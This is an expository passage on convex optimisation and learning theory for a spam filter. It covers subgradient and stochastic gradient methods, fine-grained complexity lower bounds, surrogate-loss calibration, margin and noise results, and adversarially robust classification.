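Suppose a learner has stopped at w = (0.4, 0.4). The loss is 0.2 on each of emails A, B and C and 1.8 on D, so P, which includes the penalty, is 0.616. Setting aᵢ = ½ for the first three emails and 1 for D gives a lower bound of 0.469. The difference, 0.147, is the duality gap, and the optimisation error cannot exceed it. Replacing ½ by 0.4 raises the lower bound to 0.525, so P at (0.4, 0.4) is at most 0.091 above the minimum. This choice also gives the weights 10u = (0.5, 0.5). At those weights P is exactly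 0.525, so the gap is zero and no filter has a smaller P.

For support vector machines, some choice of the aᵢ always closes the gap, a property known as strong duality. A program can therefore lower P and raise D in turn, and stop when they are close enough. The same idea has a geometric form when a halfspace separates the two classes. Training then finds the widest empty strip between the spam and the legitimate emails. Each class has a smallest convex set containing it, and no separating strip is wider than the distance between any point of one set and any point of the other. Every such pair therefore gives an upper bound on the width. *A Primal-Dual Framework for Symmetric Cone Programming* (2024) gives an algorithm that solves both problems to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Its running time is nearly linear in the size of the data, but grows like 1/ε².

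The value 0.525 is a lower bound on the penalised hinge loss, but it gives no lower bound on the number of mistakes, because the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss.

### The projected subgradient method

Suppose the learner wants to minimise a convex function f over a convex set, such as a ball of weight vectors. It starts at w₁. At each step t, it moves from the current point wₜ to wₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ is a subgradient of f at wₜ and η is the step size. If the new point is outside the set, the learner projects it onto the set by replacing it with the nearest point in the set. After T steps, it returns the average w̄ of w₁, …, w_T.

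Let w* be a minimiser, let B bound the distance from w₁ to w*, and let L bound the length of every subgradient. The proof tracks the squared distance to w*. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, so

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − ηgₜ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η·gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

The subgradient inequality with v = w* gives gₜ·(wₜ − w*) ≥ f(wₜ) − f(w*). Rearranging,

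2η·(f(wₜ) − f(w*)) ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² + η²L².

Adding this up over T steps cancels all the distances except the first, which is at most B², and the last, which the learner can drop because it enters with a minus sign. Dividing by 2ηT gives

average of f(wₜ) − f(w*) ≤ B²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

A small step size makes the first term large and a big one makes the second term large. The two are equal at η = B/(L√T), and their sum is then BL/√T. By convexity, f(w̄) is no greater than the average of the f(wₜ), so

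f(w̄) − f(w*) ≤ BL/√T.

Chewi proves the same rate for a variant that rescales every subgradient to length 1. With B = L = 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, although that number affects how much computation each step takes.

Averaging is necessary because a single step may overshoot the minimiser. On f(w) = |w|, steps of length 0.1 starting from w = 0.05 make w alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, while the average of these values converges to 0.

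The learner can also check its result instead of relying on the worst case. Suppose the set is the ball of radius B around 0 and the learner starts at 0. Averaging the T lower bounds it has collected shows that

ρ ≤ (average of gₜ·wₜ) + B·‖average of gₜ‖.

It can compute both terms as it goes. The proof above works with any point of the ball in place of w*, so this certificate is never worse than BL/√T and may be much better.

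This method takes 10¹² steps to reach an error of one in a million. Cutting-plane methods use the same subgradients to narrow the search. Any minimiser lies on one side of the hyperplane through wₜ perpendicular to gₜ, so the learner can discard the other side. If wₜ is the centre of gravity of the region that remains, then by a lemma of Grünbaum each cut removes at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%. With 100 weights and B = L = 1, about 1,200 cuts are enough for an error of 0.01, and about 3,200 for one in a million. The centre of gravity is hard to compute in many dimensions, so practical versions cut through points that are easier to compute, which takes more steps.

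### A guarantee for a procedure that can be run

For a convex loss, the provider can now fill in ρ in the bound 2ε + ρ on the excess risk. The hinge loss on an email has subgradients no longer than the email's feature vector, so scaling all feature vectors to length at most 1 gives L = 1. For linear predictors with weights of length at most B, a refinement of the uniform convergence argument bounds the expected excess risk of the exact minimiser by 2BL/√m, for m training emails. Adding the optimisation error gives, on average over training sets,

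R(w̄) ≤ R(w*) + 2BL/√m + BL/√T,

where w* is now the weight vector in the ball with the lowest risk.

With B = 1, 10,000 emails and 10,000 steps, the excess risk is at most 0.03 on average. Unlike the classical theorem for the 0-1 loss, this bound applies to the output of a program that finishes. It also does not depend on the number of words. Chewi points out that an argument based on the VC dimension would not show this independence, because it in effect counts parameters, whereas here the length of the weight vector measures the size of the class.

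Each of the 10,000 steps computes a subgradient on each of the 10,000 emails, which makes 100 million subgradient computations in total.

### One pass over the data

Stochastic gradient descent needs only 10,000 of them. At step t it uses the subgradient gₜ of the loss on the t-th email alone, then discards that email. After one pass over the m emails, it returns the average of the weight vectors it computed.

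Write ℓₜ for the loss on the t-th email. It is a convex function of the weights, so ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(w*) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − w*). The derivation for the subgradient method used no other property of f, and it goes through even though the function changes at every step. For any sequence of emails, therefore,

average of ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(w*) ≤ BL/√m.

The learner computed wₜ from the first t − 1 emails only. The t-th email is new to it, so the expected loss of wₜ on that email is exactly the risk of wₜ, as with a predictor fixed in advance. Taking expectations on both sides, and using the convexity of the risk, gives

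expected R(w̄) ≤ R(w*) + BL/√m.

This argument uses neither the empirical risk minimiser nor uniform convergence. The bound holds even if another weight vector in the ball has a much lower empirical risk than w̄. With B = 1 and 10,000 emails, the expected excess risk is at most 0.01. That is a third of the bound for the subgradient method, but both figures are upper bounds, and Chewi describes the statistical performance of the two approaches as comparable. The main difference is that this approach takes less computation, by a factor of about m.

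The bound grows with B. If a good filter needs weights of length 10, the bound for 10,000 emails rises to 0.1, and reaching 0.01 takes a million emails. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic with curvature α, the expected excess risk falls to the order of L²/(αm).

The proof works only for a single pass over the emails. On a second pass the weights already depend on each email, so the loss on that email is no longer an unbiased estimate of the weights' risk. In practice learners often make many passes, and analysing them requires a different argument.

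### Convex functions that are hard to evaluate

The subgradient method's guarantee bounds the number of steps, and each step requires computing a subgradient. Chewi separates the number of steps from the work in each one by counting only the queries a method makes to the function and ignoring all other computation. He adds that it is hard to find functions that people need to minimise but can't evaluate.

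Some convex functions are hard to compute. For example, suppose every pair of n vertices has a weight, and let f be the largest total weight of pairs that can be separated by dividing the vertices into two groups. For any one division, the separated weight is a linear function of the pair weights, so f is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. But if the weight is 1 for the edges of a graph and 0 for all other pairs, f is the size of the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute. For the four-vertex graph from the colouring example, the maximum cut is 4, obtained by separating vertices 1 and 4 from 2 and 3. For a large graph, no efficient method is known for taking even one subgradient step. Losses of this type arise when a predictor has to label many linked items at once, because the convex loss then involves a maximum over all joint labellings.

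Even the problem of finding the halfspace with the fewest errors has a convex form. For m emails, a halfspace's errors can be recorded as a list of m zeros and ones, and the training error is the average of the list, which is a linear function. Consider the smallest convex set that contains every list a halfspace can produce. A linear function on this set reaches its minimum at a corner, and every corner is the list of an actual halfspace, so the minimum over the set equals the minimum over halfspaces. But projecting onto the set is NP-hard, because a learner that could do it efficiently could solve the original problem. BL is at most 1 here, so 4m² steps would bring the learner within half an error of the minimum, which is enough to determine the exact number of errors.

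### When polynomial time is too slow

Convex problems solvable in polynomial time may still take too long on large data sets, and kernel methods are an example. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−C‖x − x′‖²) falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel support vector machine labels a new email by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training emails, which allows curved boundaries. Finding the weights is a convex problem, but its usual form uses the similarity between every pair of training emails. With a million emails that is 10¹² numbers, or 8 terabytes in double precision.

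In *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) argued that this quadratic running time is unavoidable for very accurate solutions, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). Their argument begins with a search problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. Checking all pairs takes about n² comparisons.

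The proof that the support vector machine needs near-quadratic time has three parts.

1. *From logic to vectors.* Split the variables of a formula into two halves and list all the assignments to each half. Give each half-assignment a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment already makes the clause true and 1 if not. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors share no 1. With N variables each list has 2^(N/2) entries, so an algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors that takes time n^1.9 would decide satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which SETH forbids.
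2. *From shared ones to distance.* Sort the vectors by how many ones they contain. Suppose a has p ones and b has q, and both have d entries. After every entry of b is flipped, the two differ in d − p − q + 2(a·b) places. This is smallest when they share no 1, so a search for an orthogonal pair becomes a search for a close pair.
3. *From distance to support vector machines.* Solve three problems: one on the first list with every label +1, one on the second list with every label −1, and one on both lists together. If no pair is close, the kernel between the lists is negligible, and the third optimal value is almost exactly the sum of the other two. A close pair breaks this equality.

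The third part requires extreme precision. The constant C in the proof is 100·log n, so one extra differing entry divides the kernel by n¹⁰⁰, and even the close pair has a tiny kernel value. The lower bound therefore applies only to solutions whose relative error is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. A learner gains nothing from such accuracy, since its statistical error is of the order of 1/√n. Backurs and colleagues make this point, and note that stochastic gradient descent avoids their bound because its running time can grow polynomially with 1/ρ. For a fixed accuracy, the number of steps then need not grow with n. However, a full pass over a million emails can still take half a trillion kernel evaluations, because the predictor after t steps is a sum over up to t earlier emails. The bounds also concern worst-case data. On well-behaved data, learners can approximate the kernel with a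 moderate number of explicit features.

Two of their lower bounds for neural networks hold even when less precision is required. Training only the top layer of a network with one hidden layer is a convex problem, but with n hidden units and n examples it takes near-quadratic time under SETH to reach a relative error of 1/(4n), which is still finer than 1/√n. Under SETH, no algorithm computes the gradient for m examples and n units in much less than n·m time, so processing a batch of examples together cannot be much faster than processing them one by one.

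### What is known since the refutation of SETH

The refutation of SETH in October 2026 removed the assumption behind these lower bounds but did not disprove them. The translation runs from satisfiability to Orthogonal Vectors, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability does not yield one for Orthogonal Vectors. Chukhin (2026) reports in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the new algorithms are not known to solve Orthogonal Vectors in time n^(2−η) for any fixed η > 0. For vectors with c·log n entries, the best known method takes time n^(2−1/O(log c)), which approaches n² as c grows. The conjecture that no algorithm does fundamentally better is still open, and the results of Backurs and colleagues follow directly from it.

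It is now less clear how much confidence the conjecture deserves, since SETH was one of the main reasons to believe it. Chukhin also notes that the 3SUM conjecture, which is also central to the field, was refuted in the same month. It held that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes time close to n², but there is an algorithm that takes time n^1.9992.

Two papers from November 2026 offer other support. Chukhin proves, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits of any fixed depth need at least n^(2−η) gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors, for every η > 0, once the vectors have enough entries (a fixed power of log n). The theorem does not cover ordinary programs, which correspond to circuits whose depth can grow. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) replaces SETH with the hypothesis that no deterministic algorithm saves a fixed fraction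 of the exponent of exhaustive search on a special family of formulas. The clauses of these formulas lengthen with the logarithm of the number of variables, and each formula has either one satisfying assignment or none. The new algorithms do not refute this hypothesis, because their guarantee is for clauses of fixed length.

Under this hypothesis, Orthogonal Vectors again needs near-quadratic time, at least for deterministic algorithms. Zhou shows that the lower bound carries over to any problem to which Orthogonal Vectors reduces with little increase in size. He applies this to comparing strings and sequences, not to kernels. The reduction of Backurs and colleagues keeps the number of points and their dimension almost unchanged, so it probably meets the same condition. The hypothesis is only months old, so few people can have tried to refute it.

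The best known upper bound on computing time has also fallen for kernel ridge regression, which fits numerical targets by solving a system of n linear equations in n unknowns. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, but the system can be solved as fast as two n × n matrices can be multiplied. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI reduced the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved a month later that arithmetic circuits cannot improve on it. For a million examples, n³ is 10¹⁸, n^2.25 is about 3 · 10¹³ and n² is 10¹², ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous in fast matrix algorithms. The lower bound is for general matrices, so it leaves open whether the special structure of a Gaussian kernel matrix allows an exact solution in time closer to n².

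## Replacing the 0-1 loss with a convex one

Minimising the hinge loss gives only an upper bound on the share of emails the filter mislabels. The hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a filter with a hinge risk of 0.30 mislabels at most 30% of new email. Unlike the classical guarantee, this bound does not compare the filter's error rate with the lowest one in the class.

The hinge loss is one of several convex surrogate losses, which learners minimise in place of the 0-1 loss. They all depend on the margin z = y·f(x), where f(x) is a real-valued score, and the filter marks an email as spam if its score is positive. The margin is negative exactly when the filter is wrong. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), logistic regression uses ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses e^(−z). With a linear score f(x) = w·x, each loss is a convex function of the weights, so a subgradient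 method can minimise it. Researchers mostly regarded the substitution as a heuristic for avoiding an NP-hard problem until Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out how it affects the error rate.

### One kind of email at a time

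Let p be the probability that an email with word counts x is spam. If p = 0.8, a filter that marks all such emails as spam errs on 20% of them, and one that lets them all through errs on 80%. The worse decision therefore has an error rate 0.6 higher, or |2p − 1| higher in general.

Now give these emails a score s. Their expected loss under a surrogate φ is

C(s) = p·φ(s) + (1 − p)·φ(−s).

For the hinge loss and a score between −1 and 1, this is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 − (2p − 1)s. With p = 0.8 it falls to 0.4 at s = 1 and rises again beyond that. A score of zero or less, which leads to the wrong decision, gives an expected hinge loss of at least 1. The wrong decision therefore costs at least 0.6 in extra hinge loss, the same as its cost in extra errors, and the two costs agree for every other p as well. The right decision costs nothing in extra errors and cannot have a negative cost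 in hinge loss. Averaging over all kinds of email gives

R(f) − R* ≤ R_hinge(f) − R*_hinge,

where R(f) is the error rate of the filter, R_hinge(f) is its hinge risk, and the starred quantities are the lowest values that any function of the word counts can attain. If the provider's hinge risk is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest possible. Minimising the 0-1 loss itself could not improve on this by more than that point.

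### Calibration and the ψ-transform

The same argument works for other losses, but the amount of excess error that a given excess loss allows may differ. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss *classification-calibrated* if, for every p other than ½, the lowest C(s) among scores at zero or on the wrong side of it is higher than the lowest C(s) overall. A learner that minimises such a loss perfectly for each kind of email always makes the better decision.

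The size of the difference determines the exchange rate. Let θ = |2p − 1| be the cost of a wrong decision in extra errors. The ψ-transform ψ(θ) is the matching cost in surrogate loss, which is the lowest C(s) on the wrong side minus the lowest C(s) overall. (If the result is not a convex function of θ, as can happen with a non-convex loss, ψ is the largest convex function that lies below it.) For any function f and any source of data,

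ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

The proof starts from the definition of ψ, which implies that for each kind of email, ψ of the excess error is at most the excess surrogate loss. Because ψ is convex, ψ of the average excess error is at most the average of ψ over all kinds of email, so the inequality also holds for the averages. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no better function can replace ψ, since for every excess error θ some source of data brings the two sides as close together as one likes.

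A convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. The slope of C(s) at s = 0 is (2p − 1)·φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative, moving the score from zero towards the more likely label lowers the expected loss, so by convexity the minimum lies on that side. The hinge loss meets this condition because its kink is at z = 1, not at zero.

Moving that kink to zero gives max(0, −z), which fails because a score of zero for every email already minimises it. A strictly convex, decreasing loss can also fail. Bartlett and colleagues' example equals e^(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0, so its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. For any p between ⅓ and ⅔, a score of exactly zero minimises the expected loss, and that score does not indicate which label is more likely.

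### What the logistic loss costs

For the logistic loss, the lowest C(s) is the entropy −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), and the lowest on the wrong side is ln 2, at a score of zero. The difference is at least θ²/2, which gives the bound that also follows from Zhang's constants:

R(f) − R* ≤ √( 2·(R_logistic(f) − R*_logistic) ).

An excess logistic risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the excess error is at most √0.02, or about 14 percentage points, whereas an excess hinge risk of 0.01 guarantees that it is at most one point. The table compares four losses. Its third column shows the score that minimises the expected loss on emails with an 80% chance of being spam, and its last column shows how small the excess surrogate risk must be to guarantee an excess error of at most two percentage points.

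| Loss | Formula | Best score at p = 0.8 | Excess surrogate risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 0.6 | 0.0004 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.39 | 0.0002 |

The other three losses have a weaker bound on excess classification error than the hinge loss, but their best scores can be converted into estimates of p, the probability that an email is spam. A provider needs these estimates if it wants to delete only the emails that are almost certainly spam. The best hinge score is 1 whether p is 60% or 99%, so the provider can't use it to tell such emails apart. Zhang considered this a significant drawback of the support vector machine.

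The square root is also a worst case, which arises when many emails are almost equally likely to be spam or not. If the likelier label has a probability of at least 90% for every kind of email, a bound stated in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) limits the excess error to about 2.7 times the excess logistic risk. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 then guarantees an excess error of at most 2.7 percentage points instead of 14.

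With m training emails, strongly convex losses have the faster 1/m rate, but taking the square root slows this to 1/√m, which the hinge loss achieves without a square root. Under the low-noise condition the square root disappears, so the 1/m rate carries over to the error rate. Bartlett and colleagues proved a more general result, in which the rate improves gradually as ambiguous emails become rarer.

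### All functions or only halfspaces

The starred quantities in these inequalities are minima over all measurable functions of the word counts, a condition that excludes only pathological functions. The inequalities hold for a halfspace too, but they compare it with the best filter of any kind, so the right-hand side includes the approximation error of the class, measured in surrogate risk. Neither convex optimisation nor more data reduces this error. The argument for one kind of email at a time assumed that the learner could choose a score for each kind separately, but a linear predictor has to score all of them with the same weights.

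Take a single feature x and the predictors f(x) = wx, which have one weight and no constant. Every label is +1. Of the emails, 90% have x = 0.1 and 10% have x = −1. Any positive w labels the first group correctly and errs on the second, so the best error rate in the class is 10%. Any negative w errs on 90%. The hinge risk is

0.9·max(0, 1 − 0.1w) + 0.1·max(0, 1 + w),

which equals 1 + 0.01w for w between −1 and 10 and rises outside that range.

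| Weight w | Hinge loss at x = 0.1 | Hinge loss at x = −1 | Hinge risk | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | (all scores are zero) |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 1.10 | 10% |

The hinge minimiser is w = −1, which errs on 90% of emails. Its excess hinge risk within the class is zero, so the guarantee from convex optimisation holds, and more data or computing time would only bring the learner closer to w = −1. The inequality of Zhang and Bartlett and colleagues also holds. A constant score of 1 makes no errors and has zero hinge loss, so both starred quantities are zero and the inequality becomes 0.90 ≤ 0.99.

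Another convex loss that passes the calibration test would not help. At w = 0, the slope of the surrogate risk is φ′(0) times the average of y·x, which here is 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 1 = −0.01. For any such loss, φ′(0) is negative, so the slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative w. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses therefore all select a predictor that errs on 90% of emails. This happens because each outlier is ten times as far from zero as the other emails, which outweighs the small number of outliers.

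Adding a constant b to the predictor solves the problem in this example, because a constant score fits data whose labels are all the same. In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) use a two-sided version in which adding a constant doesn't help. They move half of each group to the mirror-image position and label it −1, which leaves every product y·x unchanged. By symmetry and convexity, some minimiser has b = 0, and the calculation is the same as before. By making the outliers rarer and the other points closer to zero, they bring the best halfspace's error rate near 0 and the convex minimiser's near 1.

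A richer class of predictors can remove the difficulty. Zhang proved that the error rate of certain kernel methods, with a penalty tuned to the sample size, approaches the lowest possible for any data distribution as the sample grows. Ben-David and colleagues object that such results usually describe only the limit of infinite data, and that a learner with a fixed class needs a guarantee comparing its error with that of the best predictor in the class.

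### Bounds that take the class into account

*H-consistency bounds* are an attempt to supply that comparison. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops them for linear predictors and for neural networks with one hidden layer, among other classes. They relate the excess error within a class H to the excess surrogate risk within the same class. For the hinge loss and a class whose scores can take any value at each x, the bound is

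R(h) − R_H + M ≤ R_hinge(h) − R_hinge,H + M_hinge,

where R_H and R_hinge,H are the lowest error rate and hinge risk in the class. The terms M and M_hinge are *minimisability gaps*. Each is the lowest risk in the class minus the risk that would be attainable if the learner could pick a different member of the class for each kind of email.

In the one-dimensional example, w = 10 has zero hinge loss at x = 0.1, and w = −1 has zero hinge loss at x = −1. Picking w separately for each point would bring the hinge risk to zero, so M_hinge = 0.99. For errors, M = 0.10 by the same reasoning. Since the hinge minimiser has no excess hinge risk within the class, the bound on its excess error is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. Its actual excess error is 0.80. The bound is correct and nearly exact, but it does not reassure the provider, because the surrogate's whole failure is in the gap term.

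The gap depends on the class and on the unknown data distribution, and the learner cannot reduce it by training or, in general, estimate it. It is never larger than the approximation error of the class and is often smaller, so these bounds improve on the older ones. When the class is rich enough for the approximation error to be negligible, the gaps are negligible too, and the bound becomes a direct comparison with the best predictor in the class. Zhong argues that smooth losses differ mainly in their gaps, because the usual ones all share the square-root exchange rate.

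Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, found smooth losses that avoid the square root. The hinge loss has a linear exchange rate, but because of its kink the subgradient method's error shrinks only like 1/√T after T steps. On a smooth loss, gradient methods can achieve 1/T or better. Their construction joins a straight segment to smooth tails. With tails taken from the logistic loss it is

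- 1 − z + 2·ln 2 for z between −1 and 1,
- 2·ln(1 + e^(1−z)) for z above 1,
- 2·ln(1 + e^(−1−z)) + 2 for z below −1.

The pieces have equal values where they meet, and both have slope −1 there, so the loss is convex and differentiable everywhere. The logistic loss has a square root in its bound because it is curved at zero, so two scores on either side of zero have almost the same expected loss when p is close to ½. On the straight segment, the expected loss changes in proportion to 2p − 1, as it does for the hinge loss. Mohri and Zhong also report that the multi-class version beat the usual cross-entropy loss by 2.6% on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels.

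Their bound still contains the minimisability gaps. The linear-core loss is convex and has slope −1 at zero, so minimising it on the one-dimensional data also gives a negative w, which misclassifies 90% of the emails. The loss improves the rate in the bound relating the two risks, but it does not change which predictors can be found by minimising a convex loss.

### What a margin buys

A guarantee for halfspaces that avoids the gap term needs a stronger assumption than that a good halfspace exists. Here the assumption is that, with feature vectors scaled to length at most 1, some weight vector of length at most B has a margin z of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of emails. Ben-David and colleagues call ν the margin error. It includes emails on the wrong side of the hyperplane and those on the right side but too close to it.

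The hinge loss of this filter is zero on the emails with a margin of at least 1. On the rest it is at most 1 + B, because no score is below −B. Its hinge risk is therefore at most (B + 1)ν. The hinge minimiser has a hinge risk no higher than that, and its error rate is at most its hinge risk, so

error rate of the hinge minimiser ≤ (B + 1)·ν.

If B = 10 and ν = 0.1%, the minimiser errs on at most 1.1% of emails. In the one-dimensional example, w = 10 has a margin error of 10%, so the bound is 110%, which is vacuous. If fewer than one in eleven emails is an outlier, (B + 1)ν is below 1 and the hinge minimiser becomes w = 10, the correct choice.

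The factor B + 1 is a high price, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no convex loss can reduce it by more than half. For any convex loss, some data with margin error ν leave the minimiser with an error rate of at least the smaller of (B + 1)ν/2 and ½. Their construction, with B = 9 and ν = 1%, puts

- 95% of the emails at x = 1/9, labelled spam;
- 4% at x = −1/9, labelled legitimate;
- 1% at x = −1, labelled spam.

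The filter with score 9x errs only on the last group, where its score is −9 and its hinge loss is 10, so its hinge risk is 0.10. A filter that gives every email a score of 1 has a hinge loss of 2 on the legitimate emails and none elsewhere, so its hinge risk is 0.08. A filter that labels the legitimate emails correctly and keeps a margin of 1 on the 95% must have a slope of more than 4.5, and its hinge risk is then at least 0.09. The hinge minimiser therefore marks everything as spam and errs on 4% of emails, compared with 1% for the filter with score 9x. Logistic regression marks both the 95% and the 4% as spam and misclassifies the last group, so it errs on 5%.

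For an arbitrary convex loss, the proof uses the fact that a convex function never lies below its tangent. The loss is therefore at least as large everywhere as some rescaled hinge loss, so filters that get the 4% right have at least as much loss as before. Ben-David and colleagues then show, after a suitable rescaling, that marking everything as spam still gives a lower loss.

Some losses do much worse than the factor of two. For the exponential loss, the lower bound grows exponentially with B until it reaches ⅛. With B = 10 and a margin error of one email in ten thousand, the exponential loss's minimiser has an error rate of at least 12.5% on some data, whereas the hinge minimiser's is at most 0.11%. For the squared hinge loss, the lower bound grows like B². The logistic loss behaves like the hinge loss when B is large, since both grow linearly on badly misclassified emails.

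This ordering does not follow from calibration, which all of these losses satisfy. It is a worst-case ordering, and the differences may not appear on data without distant outliers. Matching the best margin error exactly is also computationally hard under cryptographic assumptions, even for improper learners, so convexity is not the only obstacle. However, Ben-David and colleagues note that Long and Servedio found an efficient improper learner that improves on the convex guarantee by a factor of about log B.

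### Bell-shaped data

All the data sets in these lower bounds have a few emails placed to do the most damage. With features that follow a standard Gaussian distribution, outliers are rare and no direction is special, so a convex loss might be expected to do well. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that it still falls short. Write opt for the error rate of the best halfspace through the origin. They constructed a single pattern of label noise for which every convex, decreasing loss has a minimiser with an error rate of at least order

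opt·√(ln(1/opt)).

The noise flips the labels of emails far from the origin. Its effect is easiest to calculate for the convex loss −z with weights of fixed length, because the minimiser then points in the direction of the average of y·x. Suppose w* is the correct direction, u is a direction perpendicular to it, and the noise flips the labels of spam whose coordinate along u is above 2.33 and of legitimate emails whose coordinate is below −2.33, which is 1% of emails in all. The flipped emails lie on average 2.67 from zero along u, so they tilt the average of y·x by about 4 degrees. The resulting halfspace misclassifies about 2.9% of emails, while w* misclassifies 1%. If the noise affects only one email in ten thousand, the flipped emails lie further out, and the ratio of the two error rates rises to about 4.2.

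The growth is slow for Gaussian data but faster when distant emails are more common. For log-concave distributions, whose tails may fall only exponentially, the lower bound is of order opt·ln(1/opt). For heavy-tailed distributions it is of order opt^(1−1/s), where a larger s means lighter tails. With s = 3 and opt = 1%, this bound is about 4.6%, ignoring constants.

The loss on a misclassified email grows at least linearly with its distance from the hyperplane for every decreasing convex loss, and the noise exploits this. A bounded loss would limit the influence of each email, but the only bounded convex function on the whole line is a constant, as *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020) points out. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore gave up convexity. They minimise the average of the sigmoid

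1 / (1 + e^(z/σ))

over weight vectors of length 1. This is a smoothed 0-1 loss, close to 1 for emails well on the wrong side and close to 0 for those well on the right side. Stochastic gradient descent on it reaches an error rate of at most a constant times opt, plus ε, using a number of examples of order d/ε⁴ (up to logarithmic factors) for d features. The constant-multiple guarantee that Huang and Juba list as the best known comes from this result.

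The loss is non-convex and may have many stationary points, but the main lemma in the proof shows that its gradient is bounded away from zero at every weight vector that makes more than a small angle with both w* and its opposite. The learner therefore ends up near one of the two, and can use a fresh sample to tell which. If the width σ is too small, only emails very close to the current hyperplane affect the gradient, and all of those may be mislabelled. The lemma therefore requires σ to be at least a constant multiple of opt.

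The result covers Gaussian data and a broad family of other distributions, including heavy-tailed ones, whose density is neither too concentrated nor too thin near the centre, so it does not contradict the hardness of learning halfspaces on arbitrary data. We do not fully know how badly convex losses do on Gaussian data. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* proves an upper bound of about √opt on their error. For opt = 1% that is of order 10%, while the lower bound is of order 2%.

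Randomly corrupted labels also cause trouble when the inputs are arbitrary. Under Massart noise, each email's label is wrong with a probability that may vary from email to email but never exceeds a known limit below ½. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm whose error is approximately that limit. It minimises a convex loss, keeps the predictions only where the score is large, and repeats this on the remaining emails. The paper also proves that no other convex loss can reduce the error in the region where predictions are kept by more than a constant factor.

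### Emails that an attacker can alter

A spammer can change a few words to get past the filter. The adversarial error rate counts an email as an error if some change of size at most r to its features would make the filter mislabel it. The corresponding surrogate uses the largest loss that any such change can cause. If the loss is convex, minimising this surrogate may not minimise the adversarial error rate, even when the learner can choose any function.

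Frank recounts an example in which spam and legitimate email are equally common and both are spread evenly over the same ball of radius r. A filter that marks everything as spam has an adversarial error rate of 50%, which is the lowest possible. Another function scores 1/n everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it scores −1/n. From any email in the ball, the attacker can reach both the centre and other points in the ball, so every email counts as an error. The largest loss the attacker can cause is always φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. For a convex loss, φ(0) is the lowest possible adversarial surrogate risk here, because the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is never below φ(0). A learner could therefore drive the surrogate risk towards its minimum while the adversarial error rate stayed at 100%.

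Losses for which that average falls below φ(0) at some score do not have this problem, but they must be non-convex. One example is the ramp min(1, max(0, 1 − z/c)) for a constant c > 0, a hinge loss capped at 1. Frank proved that for such losses the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess adversarial surrogate risk.

The example is unusual because the two kinds of email are indistinguishable everywhere. If the data have a density and the best robust classifier is essentially unique, minimising a convex adversarial surrogate leads to the lowest adversarial error rate. Frank's bounds for this case depend on the distribution of the emails after an optimal attack, and become linear if no altered email is nearly equally likely to be spam or legitimate. The provider does not know that distribution. These results also again make comparisons with the best function of any kind.

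## Replacing a sparsity constraint with a convex one

Suppose the mail provider also wants to predict how much storage each account will need next year. It has records of m past accounts, each represented by a vector x of p numbers, such as messages received per day. Fitting a linear predictor w·x by minimising the average squared error is a convex problem. But if p is larger than m, least squares usually fits the training data perfectly, noise included. The provider may therefore allow only k of the p weights to be non-zero, which also gives it a formula short enough to read. Statisticians call this problem best subset selection.

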